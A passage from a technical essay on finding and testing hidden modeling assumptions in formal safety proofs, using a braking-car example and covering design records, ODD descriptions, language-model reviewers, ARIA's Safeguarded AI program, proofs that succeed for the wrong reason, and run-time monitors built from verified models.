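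A competent outsider knows the field and can read the notation but did not help build the model. For the braking car, this could be a brake engineer who reads Lean. The axiom `a_eq` is inspectable because the engineer can find it in the list of axioms, see that it sets the deceleration to 8 m/s², and delete it to confirm that the proof of `no_collision` fails. The engineer can also find `State` in the code, but the assumption of a dry, level road behind it is not inspectable. Nothing next to `d` and `v` mentions such a road, and the engineer would have to rebuild the model with more variables to learn which guarantee depends on it.

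A modeling choice can be easy to inspect and still be bad. For example, a designer might state clearly that a car needs dry roads and then sell it in a rainy country.

### A record for each choice

The simplest way to let an outsider inspect a modeling choice is to write down what they need to know about it. The table below does this for four choices in the car's model, one each about variables, granularity, time and influences. The evidence is invented, and the collision speeds come from earlier examples.

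| Choice | Alternative rejected | Condition on the world | Guarantee affected | Evidence | Sign of violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only distance and speed are variables | Add road friction | The brakes deliver at least 8 m/s² wherever the car brakes | No collision (wet road: hits at 11.4 to 12.2 m/s) | 200 brake tests, all on a dry, level track | Speed falls by less than 0.8 m/s per check during braking |
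| Distance is an exact number | 5 m cells, braking from 30 m | The reading never exceeds the true distance | No collision (sensor that reports cell centers: hits at up to 5.7 m/s) | The sensor's data sheet | Readings don't fall by 2 m per check during cruising |
| Brakes grip at the instant of the check | A 0.2-second delay, braking from 31 m | The brakes have no delay | No collision (0.2-second delay: hits at 5.7 to 8.0 m/s) | None | Speed is still 20 m/s one check after the command to brake |
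| Only the brakes change the speed | Allow a sudden gain in speed | Nothing pushes the car | No collision (truck bumps it from behind: hits at 5.3 m/s) | None | Speed rises between checks |

A reviewer can use this table without reading the proof. The first row shows that nobody tested the brakes on a wet road, and the last two show that nobody collected any evidence. The last column lists what a run-time monitor can check.

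A designer who never thought of friction could not have listed it as a rejected alternative. The designer could still have written the condition in the first row, because that condition mentions only what the brakes achieve.

A program could help keep such records complete by collecting the definitions that a theorem's statement refers to (`State` and `step` for `no_collision`) and listing any that have no record. It could not check whether the condition in a record is the right one.

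### Designations

In the 1990s Michael Jackson, a British software engineering researcher, proposed a discipline for the words in a model. Each basic formal term gets a designation, an informal rule for recognizing in the world the thing that the term stands for. For the car there could be two:

- `d` is the distance in meters, along the road, from the front bumper to the nearest part of the obstacle.
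- `v` is the car's speed over the ground in m/s.

Each of these sentences can expose a mistake, even though they look trivial. Suppose the sensor sits 1.5 m behind the front bumper and the program does not correct its readings for this. The program starts braking at readings of 25 to 27 m, when the bumper is only 23.5 to 25.5 m from the obstacle. The car hits the obstacle from three quarters of starting positions, at up to 4.9 m/s. The sign of violation in the table's second row would not reveal this mistake, because the readings still fall by 2 m per check.

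The second designation matters if the program gets its speed reading from the wheels. On ice the wheels can lock, so the reading drops to zero while the car keeps sliding. In `step`, a car with zero speed stays where it is, so the model treats the sliding car as stationary.

Jackson distinguished designations, which give a rule for recognizing in the world what a term refers to, from definitions, such as "the stopping distance is v²/16", which only build new terms out of existing ones. He advised modelers to designate few terms and define the rest from them, so that a reviewer has only a few terms to compare with the world. At Thule, a designation for "incoming missile" would have needed a rule for recognizing one from a radar echo. A reviewer could then have asked what else returns such an echo, although we can't know whether anyone would have thought of the moon.

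Designations cover only the terms a model contains, so they don't help when a term is missing. Jackson argued for them using worked examples rather than experiments, so it is hard to say how many mistakes they catch. They are also difficult to apply to learned world models, whose latent coordinates have no names. An engineer would have to designate a probe's output instead, for example by specifying which speed it estimates.

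### The ODD protocol

Ecologists have long used a standard format to describe models. They often use agent-based models, which simulate many individuals, such as fish or people, that each follow rules. Early descriptions of these models were often incomplete, and readers didn't know where to find specific information. In 2006 a group of modelers introduced the ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details) protocol. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) revised it in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*.

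An ODD description has seven elements: purpose and patterns; entities, state variables and scales; process overview and scheduling; design concepts; initialization; input data; and submodels. For the braking car, the second element would list distance, speed and the 0.1-second step. The third would give the order in which the sensor, program and brakes act. Readers can find most of the modeling choices in these two elements.

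The patterns are observations of the real system that modelers use to judge whether a model is realistic enough. They come first because they can guide the choice of variables, which helps modelers find omissions. If the car's designer had written down the pattern "cars take longer to stop in the rain", they could have noticed that a model with only distance and speed cannot reproduce it.

The design concepts act as a checklist of 11 topics, including sensing, interaction and randomness. A designer who has to write "interaction: none" may well think of the truck behind. But the protocol lets modelers leave out concepts that don't apply, which removes the line where a reader might have noticed the omission. A record for safety purposes should require modelers to write "none" and give a reason.

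The protocol originally described only what a model contains. The 2020 version adds an optional section to each element for the reasons behind it, and modelers can use a companion format called TRACE to document how they developed and tested the model. Making the reasons optional is sensible for scientific papers, but a reader who finds a choice without its reasons may not know what it assumes.

Grimm and colleagues report that most users at first found key parts of ODD difficult, especially the term "state variables". Many also described the model they had in mind instead of the program they had written, so the revised guidance includes the instruction "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does." By 2019 the two founding papers had thousands of citations, but the share of agent-based modeling papers that used ODD had grown significantly only in the life sciences,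 and had changed little overall since 2011.

*Using the ODD protocol and NetLogo to replicate agent-based models* (Grimm, Berger and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 exercise that tested whether ODD helps people rebuild a model. The exercise covered 18 models, all but one of them published. For each model, people who had not developed it rewrote its description in ODD, reprogrammed it in the language NetLogo, and tried to reproduce at least one main result. Most of them had little or no experience with ODD or NetLogo. The work took 2 to 12 days per model, and five on average.

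The paper reports 15 successful replications, two partial successes and one failure in its text, but 14, two and two in its results table. Eight of the original descriptions lacked key information. Six had gaps in their equations or rules, four lacked parameter values, and one left the order of events unclear. Three replications needed help from the original modelers.

Rewriting a description in a fixed format therefore seems to reveal gaps, though the exercise had no comparison group working without ODD. The exercise also tested only whether a description is complete enough to rebuild the model, so an ODD description of the braking car's model could pass even though the model omits friction.

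Grimm and colleagues describe how another team rebuilt a fairly complex model in NetLogo and could not reproduce the original results. The team then rebuilt its own version on a second platform and got different results again, which it attributed to the different programming styles the platforms require. Comparing two independent builds from one description can thus expose choices that the description left open, but not anything that both builders leave out.

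### Questions drawn from a model's structure

Besides cataloging hidden assumptions, Harel and colleagues propose a way to search for them. A reviewer or a program applies a standard question to each part of a model. The questions below are based on their proposals for state machines, with answers for the braking car.

| Feature | Question | A possible answer for the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A function with a stated interface | What does it use or affect that the interface doesn't mention? | Computing time, during which the car keeps moving |
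| Parallel regions | Can every combination of their states occur, and is each one safe? | The car can cruise while its sensor is broken |
| Separate states | Can the real system be in two of them at once? | With locked wheels, it can count as stopped and still be moving |
| A state that contains others | Does leaving it cause trouble in any of the inner states? | Switching the program off during a stop releases the brakes |
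| A transition | What happens on the way, and what if only some variables have changed? | The program is braking, but the brakes don't grip yet |
| The full set of states and transitions | Are these the only ways into and out of each real condition? | A truck can push a stopped car |

Reviewers can use software to answer some of these questions. For parallel regions, a model checker can list the combinations of states that the model can reach. If a dangerous combination, such as a moving bus with open doors, is missing from the list, the reviewer should find out what prevents it on the real bus.

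Harel and colleagues suggest asking, for every pair of entities, whether the model omits a relationship between them. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of entities. A model with 1,000 entities has 499,500 pairs, and reviewing them at one minute each would take about four years of full-time work. They propose narrowing the review with random samples, rules of thumb for picking suspicious pairs, and programs that learn from earlier reviews. But a random sample of 1% of the pairs has a 1% chance of including any particular dangerous pair.

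The questions don't mention rain either. They point to places where something could be missing, and the reviewer has to supply the knowledge about roads. Harel and colleagues propose collecting that knowledge from textbooks, regulations, competing products and accounts of famous failures, turning it into a list of issues for the field, and comparing the list with the model. They also recommend reading old trouble reports that engineers closed because "everything worked as expected". These reports are useful because each one records a case where a user's picture of the system differed from the designer's.

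### Language models as reviewers

In 2023 Harel and colleagues tried parts of this procedure on the general version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, without extra documents. In one trial they described a vehicle model that distinguished only moving from standing and engine on from engine off, and asked for further distinctions. GPT-4 gave ten, including wet and icy roads, worn tires and a heavy load. The designer of the braking car could have used that list. However, the prompt had already explained that such coarse divisions can mislead and had given examples of finer ones.

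Another trial went less well. They asked GPT-4 for the equations of motion of a pendulum and then for the assumptions behind them. It listed thirteen, including a small angle, no friction, a rigid rod and a weight concentrated at one point. It missed the assumptions that the pivot stays fixed and that the pendulum swings in a single plane. When they asked directly which points were fixed and in how many dimensions the pendulum moved, GPT-4 answered correctly and agreed that both facts belonged on its list.

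The coordinates may explain why these two were harder to find. The usual equation is

θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ

where θ is the angle from the vertical, g is gravity and L is the length of the rod. Several of the assumptions that GPT-4 named correspond to a simple change in this equation. The small-angle assumption replaces sin θ with θ, friction would add a term that depends on how fast θ changes, and a stretching rod would make L vary. But the equation describes the weight's position by one angle, measured at the pivot, which already puts the pendulum in a plane. To describe a sideways swing, the modeler needs a second angle, just as the designer of the car needs a new variable in `State` to describe friction.

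Modeling a moving pivot still takes only one angle, but it also requires the pivot's acceleration, which the equation leaves out. A pendulum hanging from the mirror of the braking car would swing around a line about 39° from the vertical, whereas the equation describes swinging around the vertical.

Another, simpler explanation is that GPT-4's list reflects the textbooks it learned from. Textbooks often state their assumptions about friction and small angles because later chapters relax them, while the pivot and the plane usually appear in a drawing without comment. We can't tell from one trial which explanation is right, or whether a second attempt would have produced a different list.

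Harel and colleagues added two standing questions to their method, asking which points are fixed and how many dimensions the problem has. Both work well on the braking car. The fixed point is the obstacle, which brings up the case of the house on a reversing truck, where the obstacle moves. The problem has one dimension, so the model leaves out hills and sideways skids.

They call these experiments rudimentary and did not score them. Language models have also improved much since 2023, so GPT-4's misses reveal little about what a current model would overlook. A useful test would give a language model formal models with known omissions, then count how many omissions it names and how many irrelevant items it adds. Irrelevant items should be counted because a long enough list will include almost anything, and reviewing it takes time. At five minutes per item, a list of 200 takes nearly 17 hours.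 The omissions should also come from unpublished cases, since a language model may recognize the Patriot battery's clock from accounts of the failure without being able to find a similar fault in a new design.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, has made the review of assumptions part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program. The program began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and will end in late 2027. Its original aims were to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable gatekeeper.

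In November 2025 the program canceled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialized machine learning for its tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each new general-purpose model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that such models would probably gain many of the needed skills without this specialized work. The program would instead broaden its own toolkit, from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents.

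Nora Ammann, who replied to the critics of guaranteed safe AI and now directs the program, set out the new plan in her May 2026 program thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. She moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools and concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She argues for auditing because AI agents will write far more proofs than people can read. A small trusted checker can verify the proofs, but then "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to understand themselves. That seems right, and it applies equally to the choice of state variables.

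One part of the program funds ways for people to steer and audit the agents' work. Ammann wants tools that bring out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, help people put tacit knowledge into words, and let them trace where a choice came from. The planned database would also keep abandoned branches and dead ends. If it works, a reviewer could see some of the rejected alternatives without anyone writing them down, though not any that nobody tried.

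An earlier funding notice, Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*, gives a more concrete example, in which AI assistants help people check sample runs of a model. Sample runs may reveal omissions that a diagram doesn't. A driver who sees the braking car stop in exactly 25 m in all 50 runs might well ask how rain affects the stopping distance.

All of this is planned work, and the thesis contains no measurements of how many hidden assumptions any tool finds. The software company HASH leads the work on these interfaces, according to its founder Vilkinsons (2026), in another post titled *Safeguarded AI*. He describes HASH's products and reports that it is working with firms on supply chains and manufacturing, but he also gives no results from trials of the auditing tools.

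The program's cybersecurity work may provide the first evidence. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". The current round closes on October 31, 2026. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will try to break into the software from each cycle.

The thesis cites an earlier American program in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by a red team, even aboard a helicopter. That is good evidence for verification, but not for the new auditing tools. ARIA could learn more from its own red team by sorting every successful attack by cause: a fault in the proof checker, a wrong specification, a false stated assumption, or something the model left out. Over enough systems, attacks in the last group would give engineers the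 kind of track record they lack when estimating the probability that a model is wrong.

### Shared blind spots and unread records

All these methods depend on reviewers, and reviewers may overlook the same things as the modeler. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of the important omissions. If their misses are independent, three reviewers together miss only 2.7%. But suppose 20% of the omissions are of a kind that nobody in the field thinks of, and each reviewer independently misses one in eight of the remaining omissions. A single reviewer still misses 30%, but three together miss just over 20%, and a hundred would still miss 20%.

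A reviewer who shares the modeler's assumptions may miss the same mistakes, just as the two sensors in the earlier example can fail together because they share a power supply. This is a particular worry when the reviewer is a language model, because language models learn from similar texts and one may also have written the formal model under review. A second copy of the same language model is therefore a poor choice of outside reviewer.

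Reviewers with different backgrounds should help more than additional reviewers of the same kind. For the car, one could ask a tire engineer, an insurance investigator and someone who drives in a snowy country. Mixing people and language models may help too. In the pendulum trial, GPT-4 produced thirteen assumptions within seconds, and people noticed two that it had missed. Accident reports are also useful because they record what happened, whether or not anyone had thought of it. However, a new kind of system may not have had any accidents yet.

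The other objection is that nobody will read the records. Four rows cover only part of a model with two variables, and a realistic model could need thousands. ODD descriptions are typically 5 to 10 pages and exceed 30 for complex models. Grimm and colleagues admit that full descriptions often end up in supplements, where people read and review them less often and less carefully. Grimm and colleagues now offer a template for short summaries, formats for describing complex parts separately, and guidance on recording only what changed since an earlier version.

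A summary helps only if it keeps the right entries. The modeler is likely to rank entries by how much they seem to matter, so a choice that wrongly looks harmless ends up at the bottom. Reading some low-ranked entries at random gives reviewers modest protection against this. Suppose a record has 500 entries, and a reviewer reads the top 50 and a random 20 of the remaining 450. If five of those 450 are dangerous, the reviewer has about a 20% chance of reading at least one of them.

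Records also go out of date. If the manufacturer replaces the car's sensor with one that runs on its own 0.1-second cycle, a reading can now be almost 2 m too long, even though the proof, the code and the record haven't changed. The manufacturer would need to link the entries to parts of the car as well as to the definitions they describe, so that ordering a new sensor brings up every condition that depends on the old one. Keeping each entry next to its definition would not be enough, because nobody edits the definition when the sensor is replaced.

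## Testing modeling choices before and during operation

Records and reviews reveal only what a person notices, but engineers can also look for harmful modeling choices by experiment. Before a system goes into use, they can change the model and check whether the proof still holds. Once the system is running, they can compare the model's predictions with measurements.

### Enlarging the model

Adding a variable turns a modeling choice into a premise, as it did with road friction, and it can also serve as a test:

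1. Choose something the model leaves out, such as a delay or an outside influence, and add it with a range of possible values.
2. Keep the program and the specification as they are.
3. Try the proof again.
4. If it fails, look for a run that violates the specification.

For example, the braking car's safety proof depends on leaving out brake delay. If the modeler lets the brakes respond up to 0.2 seconds late, the car can hit the obstacle and the proof fails.

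The fourth step matters because a proof can fail even when the system is safe. A program that brakes at 31 m stops the car in time despite the delay, but the condition d > v²/16 is no longer enough to prove it. The proof needs a new condition that includes the distance the car travels before the brakes take effect.

The modeler learns more from the test by asking how large the new quantity can get before the guarantee fails. For the program that brakes at 27 m, the longest tolerable delay is zero, because the car may start braking barely more than 25 m away and needs 25 m to stop. For the program that brakes at 31 m, it is 0.2 seconds. When a guarantee holds only if the omitted quantity is zero, the modeler needs good evidence that it is zero.

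Testing one omission at a time can miss failures that occur only when omissions combine. Suppose the program brakes at 28 m from an obstacle. The car still stops in time if the brakes respond 0.05 seconds late, because it covers 1 m in that time and has more than 25 m left. It also stops in time if the readings are 0.05 seconds old. With both delays, the car may start braking little more than 24 m from the obstacle and hit it at almost 4 m/s. Thirty possible omissions form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so testing combinations is practical only if a machine can redo the proof quickly.

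The modeler also has to decide when to stop adding variables. Werner Damm and Bernd Finkbeiner have studied whether it is useful to extend the perimeter of a world model, meaning the set of environment variables it covers. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) reports that they define an optimal world model for a given specification and a given class of strategies. This suggests leaving out a variable if no strategy in the class could do better by taking it into account. The modeler still has to list the candidate variables before applying this test.

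### Replaying accidents

Accident reports can suggest assumptions to test that nobody on the team thought of. For each report, the modeler tries to write the accident as a run of the model, with a state for every moment and an allowed transition from each state to the next. If that is impossible, the model leaves something out.

Suppose a car crashes on a wet road, and its recorder shows speeds of 20, 19.5 and 19 m/s at successive checks. The model has a state for each speed, but it only allows braking to lower the speed by exactly 0.8 m/s per check, so it lacks the transitions between these states. If the car instead hits a dog that runs out in front of the obstacle, the gap in the model is larger, because no state can represent both the dog and the obstacle.

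The run also has to end in the accident. If a modeler knew only that the Patriot battery's clock ran slow and added one slow clock to the model, the modeled battery would still track the Scud. Only a model with two different time conversions reproduces the failure. If an enlarged model includes the reported cause but doesn't produce the accident, either the model still lacks something or the report's explanation is incomplete.

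The test covers only accidents that have already happened, and it depends on what investigators wrote down. If an accident form has no field for the road surface, hundreds of wet-road crashes may look as if late braking caused them. The modeler can also use reports of near misses and of accidents with similar products.

### Comparing independent models

Two teams can independently model the same system from the same description, then compare their variables and try to prove the same program safe in both models. Suppose the brakes grip at once in one team's model but can take 0.2 seconds in the other's. The program that brakes at 27 m passes in the first model and fails in the second, so the teams know that the assumed brake delay matters and can measure the brakes.

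The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many influences both teams missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. Suppose one team lists 12 relevant influences, the other lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the relevant influences, there are 15 in total. Together the teams listed 14, so about one is missing.

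The estimate assumes that the teams overlook influences independently. If there are five more influences that nobody in the field thinks of, the lists and the estimate stay the same, but six influences are missing instead of one, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

A proof can succeed because the model excludes the situations in which the program would fail. *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) describes two such errors in models of a self-driving car.

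The models run in a loop. In each cycle, the environment chooses the obstacle's position, an untrusted driving program requests an acceleration, and a safety controller either accepts the request or brakes. The car then moves until the next cycle. The modeler restricts the environment and the driving program with assumptions, and the proof covers only runs in which all the assumptions hold.

In the first faulty model, the environment may put the obstacle anywhere that leaves the car room to stop. This seems reasonable, since no controller could avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of a moving car. The safety controller accepts a request if one cycle of maximum acceleration would not take the car past the obstacle, but it doesn't check whether the car could still stop afterward.

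In the example, the car stands 1 m from the obstacle, a cycle lasts 1 second, the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², and normal braking is 3 m/s². At maximum acceleration the car would travel exactly 1 m in one cycle, so the controller accepts a request for 1.8 m/s². A second later the car is 0.1 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s. Normal braking would need 0.54 m, and stopping within 0.1 m would require braking at more than 16 m/s², so the car hits the obstacle if the obstacle stays where it is.

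But if the obstacle stays where it is, the assumption about room to stop is false, so the proof doesn't cover that run. It covers only runs in which the obstacle has moved at least 0.44 m farther away. The theorem prover KeYmaera X therefore accepts a proof that the car never passes the obstacle.

The assumption is stated, and a reviewer might well approve it. The error comes from applying it again in every cycle, which turns "obstacles don't appear too close to a moving car" into "obstacles move away when the car gets close". Selvaraj and colleagues call a controller that relies on this an exploiting controller.

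Their remedy is to list some options that the environment must always keep, such as leaving the obstacle where it is. The proof relies on a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and after every cycle. They check whether the assumptions still permit the listed options whenever this invariant holds.

The faulty proof used the invariant that the car has not passed the obstacle. This invariant fails the check, because it holds for the car 0.1 m away, where the assumption forbids the obstacle to stay. A stronger invariant is

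v² ≤ 2a(x_c − x)

where x is the car's position, x_c is the obstacle's, and a is the deceleration under normal braking. It means that the car has room to stop, much like the condition in the braking car's proof. It passes the check, but the faulty controller doesn't preserve it, so the proof fails, as it should. A corrected controller also makes sure that the car could stop after accelerating. In the example it would require 1.67 m before accepting the request, so the car stays put, and the proof succeeds with the stronger invariant.

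The second error is an assumption so strong that it makes the safety controller unnecessary. The assumption is that the driving program never requests an acceleration that would take the car farther in one cycle than its braking distance. Since the obstacle is always at least that far away, the car can't pass it, and the proof succeeds even with the same faulty safety controller. The modeled car can also never set off, because it starts at rest, where its braking distance is zero.

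To detect this, the modeler can delete the safety controller and try the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it is not evidence that the controller works. Checking that the model has at least one safe run would not reveal the problem, because this model has such runs.

The deletion check takes little effort. It would also expose the model that placed every car at the center of its 5 m cell and the one whose steps halved the remaining distance, because in both one can prove that a car without brakes is safe.

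Selvaraj and colleagues also applied both checks to a published model of the European Train Control System, which passed. However, the checks can't find a missing variable, and someone has to choose which options the environment must keep. The original braking car still crashes on a wet road, yet it passes both checks because its obstacle never moves and the proof fails if the program never brakes.

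### Deriving assumptions that a system can check

All four tests take place before operation. Seshia and colleagues proposed that a system should also monitor the assumptions its safety depends on, and Seshia's 2019 paper develops the idea under the name introspective environment modeling. Engineers may not know what will surround a system, but they know its program and its sensors. The method therefore starts from three things:

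- a model of the system
- the sequences of sensor readings that are physically possible
- a specification written in terms of those readings

The result is an assumption under which the system meets the specification. The system must be able to check this assumption quickly during operation. The assumption must also fail early enough for the system to react before it violates the specification.

In Seshia's example, a self-driving car with a braking distance of 40 m travels at 20 m/s past a line of five slow cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. The derived assumption is that one of the two cars within the braking distance moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the other at less than 0.5 m/s. The other three may do anything. The self-driving car checks this assumption again every few milliseconds, so it doesn't need to model the other drivers' intentions.

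But the derivation also makes implicit assumptions. Seshia gives braking distances of 24 to 48 m, depending on the road surface, and picks 40 m. On a surface that requires 48 m, the car would hit, at 5 m/s, a vehicle that pulled out and stopped 45 m ahead, even though the derived assumption puts no limit on that vehicle. Seshia also allows 2 seconds for the stop, but a car that brakes evenly from 20 m/s takes 4 seconds to cover 40 m, which gives other vehicles more time to pull out. The method uses a model of the system to find what the surroundings must do, so the result depends on that model's choices about brakes and roads.

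Seshia calls doing this reasoning by hand tedious and describes an algorithm that automates it for a small problem. Car A has to keep car B in view on a road divided into ten squares, and car C may get in the way. The algorithm models this as a game and maps every way the other cars can make A lose sight of B. It then searches for the set of moves to rule out that has the lowest total penalty, where each move comes at least a chosen number of steps before the failure. With one step of warning, the resulting assumption rules out three moves from one arrangement of the cars. If the other cars make one of those moves, A hands control to its driver.

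Seshia acknowledges that the algorithm is hard to scale to large problems, needs a road that can sensibly be divided into squares, and uses a very simple model of the sensors. Selvaraj and colleagues note that exploiting controllers can also arise when an algorithm derives a controller from assumptions and goals, because the controller can satisfy its specification by making an assumption false. Their first check would therefore be useful for controllers derived this way too.

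### Monitors built from a verified model

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) turns the verified model into a run-time monitor. At each check, the monitor tests whether the model has a transition from the last measured state to the current one. If every step passes, the actual run is also a run of the model, so the safety proof applies to it. If a step fails, the monitor starts a fallback action.

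A theorem prover derives the test from the model and proves that the test is correct. For the braking car the result is simple. If d and v are the last readings and d′ and v′ the current ones, a braking step passes when

d′ = d − 0.1v + 0.04 and v′ = v − 0.8

apart from sensor error. The monitor thus gathers evidence for the claim that the proof leaves open, that the actual car behaves like the model. It does so only for steps the car has already taken.

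In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extend the chain of proofs to the executable program. The proofs leave open whether the physical surroundings fit the model, so verified monitors check this during operation. The researchers evaluated the controller and monitors on commodity robot hardware.

Monitors can also restrict a system that learns by trial and error. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* describes a method in which the system may take only actions that the proof covers, as long as the measurements fit the model. When the measurements stop fitting, the system may take any action, because no action has an applicable proof. A refined version rewards the system for reducing the mismatch, and in experiments this quickly brought it back to situations the model covers. On a wet road, a system free to take any action could release the brakes, so a designer might still prefer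 a fixed fallback.

Fulton and Platzer also describe a method that keeps several models and allows only actions that are safe in every model the data have not ruled out. With one model for dry roads and one for wet roads, the car would have to brake at 42 m until a measurement ruled out the wet-road model.

Unlike the Bayesian averaging discussed earlier, ruling models out can show engineers that the right model is not on their list. In the earlier example, a measured deceleration of 5 m/s² made the 7 m/s² model look almost certain because it was the closest of the three candidates. A monitor compares each candidate with the measurement separately. The reading is four standard deviations below 7 m/s² and even farther below 8 and 9, so all three candidates fail.

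### When the warning comes too late

On the wet road, the monitor detects the problem at the first opportunity, after 0.1 seconds of braking, when the speed is 19.5 m/s instead of the predicted 19.2. By then the car is 23 to 25 m from the obstacle, but decelerating at 5 m/s², it needs 19.5²/10, or about 38 m, to stop. The fallback action is to brake, which the car is already doing, so it hits the obstacle at the same speed as it would without a monitor.

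Selvaraj and colleagues point out that a monitor would also be too late for the exploiting controller, because the monitor would detect that the obstacle was still in the way only when the car was 0.1 m from it.

A monitor can prevent an accident only if the violation is observable while a safe action remains. For the car, suppose the first sign appears at distance D and speed v. It takes τ seconds from then until the brakes act, including any wait for the next check, and the brakes then deliver b m/s². The car covers vτ before it starts to slow and v²/(2b) while slowing, so it stops in time only if

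D > vτ + v²/(2b)

On a wet road, a roadside warning that takes half a second to process must therefore reach the car more than 10 + 40 = 50 m from the obstacle. The value of b must be the deceleration on the actual road, not the one in the failed model. If b could be arbitrarily small, no distance would be enough. Mitsch and Platzer similarly guarantee a timely fallback only if the real system's deviation from the model is bounded.

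The table applies the condition to four false assumptions from earlier examples, for a car that starts 100 m from the obstacle.

| Actual situation | First sign | Distance left | Distance needed | In time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The car travels at 21 m/s | Readings fall by 2.1 m per check | 97.9 m | 27.6 m | Yes |
| The brakes respond 0.2 seconds late | Speed is still 20 m/s one check after the command | 23 to 25 m | 27 m | No |
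| The road is wet | Speed is 19.5 m/s after one braking step | 23 to 25 m | 38 m | No |
| A truck bumps the car during braking | Speed rises from 10 to 12 m/s | At most 7.25 m | 9 m | No |

The wrong speed can be detected while the car is cruising, but braking faults can be detected only when the car brakes, so it has to test its brakes before it needs them. It could brake for one step at the first reading of 42 m or less. If its speed falls only to 19.5 m/s, as it would on a wet road, the car keeps braking and stops in time, because it began more than 40 m away. If its speed falls to 19.2 m/s, as it would on a dry road, the car releases the brakes and continues until it is 27 m away. With a noisy speed sensor, the test might need three steps to distinguish the two cases. On a dry road, the longer test would slow the car by 2.4 m/s instead of 0.8 m/s, but on a wet road it would have no downside,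 since the car has to brake anyway.

This test measures the friction only where the car is at that moment. If the road is dry at 42 m and wet from 27 m onward, the car passes the test and still crashes. The guarantee now needs the premise that the road ahead has the same friction as the road under the tires, which is the axiom `f_constant` from the enlarged model.

A monitor of this kind compares only variables that the model contains, so it cannot detect some omissions. If the model leaves out timing, for example, a leak through the timing of memory accesses changes no value in the model, and every step passes.

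### Monitors for learned world models

With a learned world model, a monitor can compare the predicted latent state with the encoding of the next observation, but this misses whatever the encoder discards. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, such a monitor would hardly register a misplaced block. The safety filter with its own encoder performed better, which is a reason to give a monitor its own encoder too, trained on what matters for safety.

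The monitor also needs sensors that reveal the danger early enough. In the bottle experiment by Kim and colleagues, a monitor with only a camera could not have raised an alarm until the spill had begun.

Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot whose latent state loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in carrying out commands leaves too little time to stop. If the robot moves at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and takes 0.5 seconds to respond, it needs 2 m to stop. A monitor can detect the wrong prediction as soon as the obstacle comes back into view, but if the obstacle is then 1.5 m away, the robot still hits it at 1.4 m/s. Slowing to 1 m/s whenever something blocks its view would reduce the stopping distance to 0.75 m, so the robot would stop in time with the same world model.
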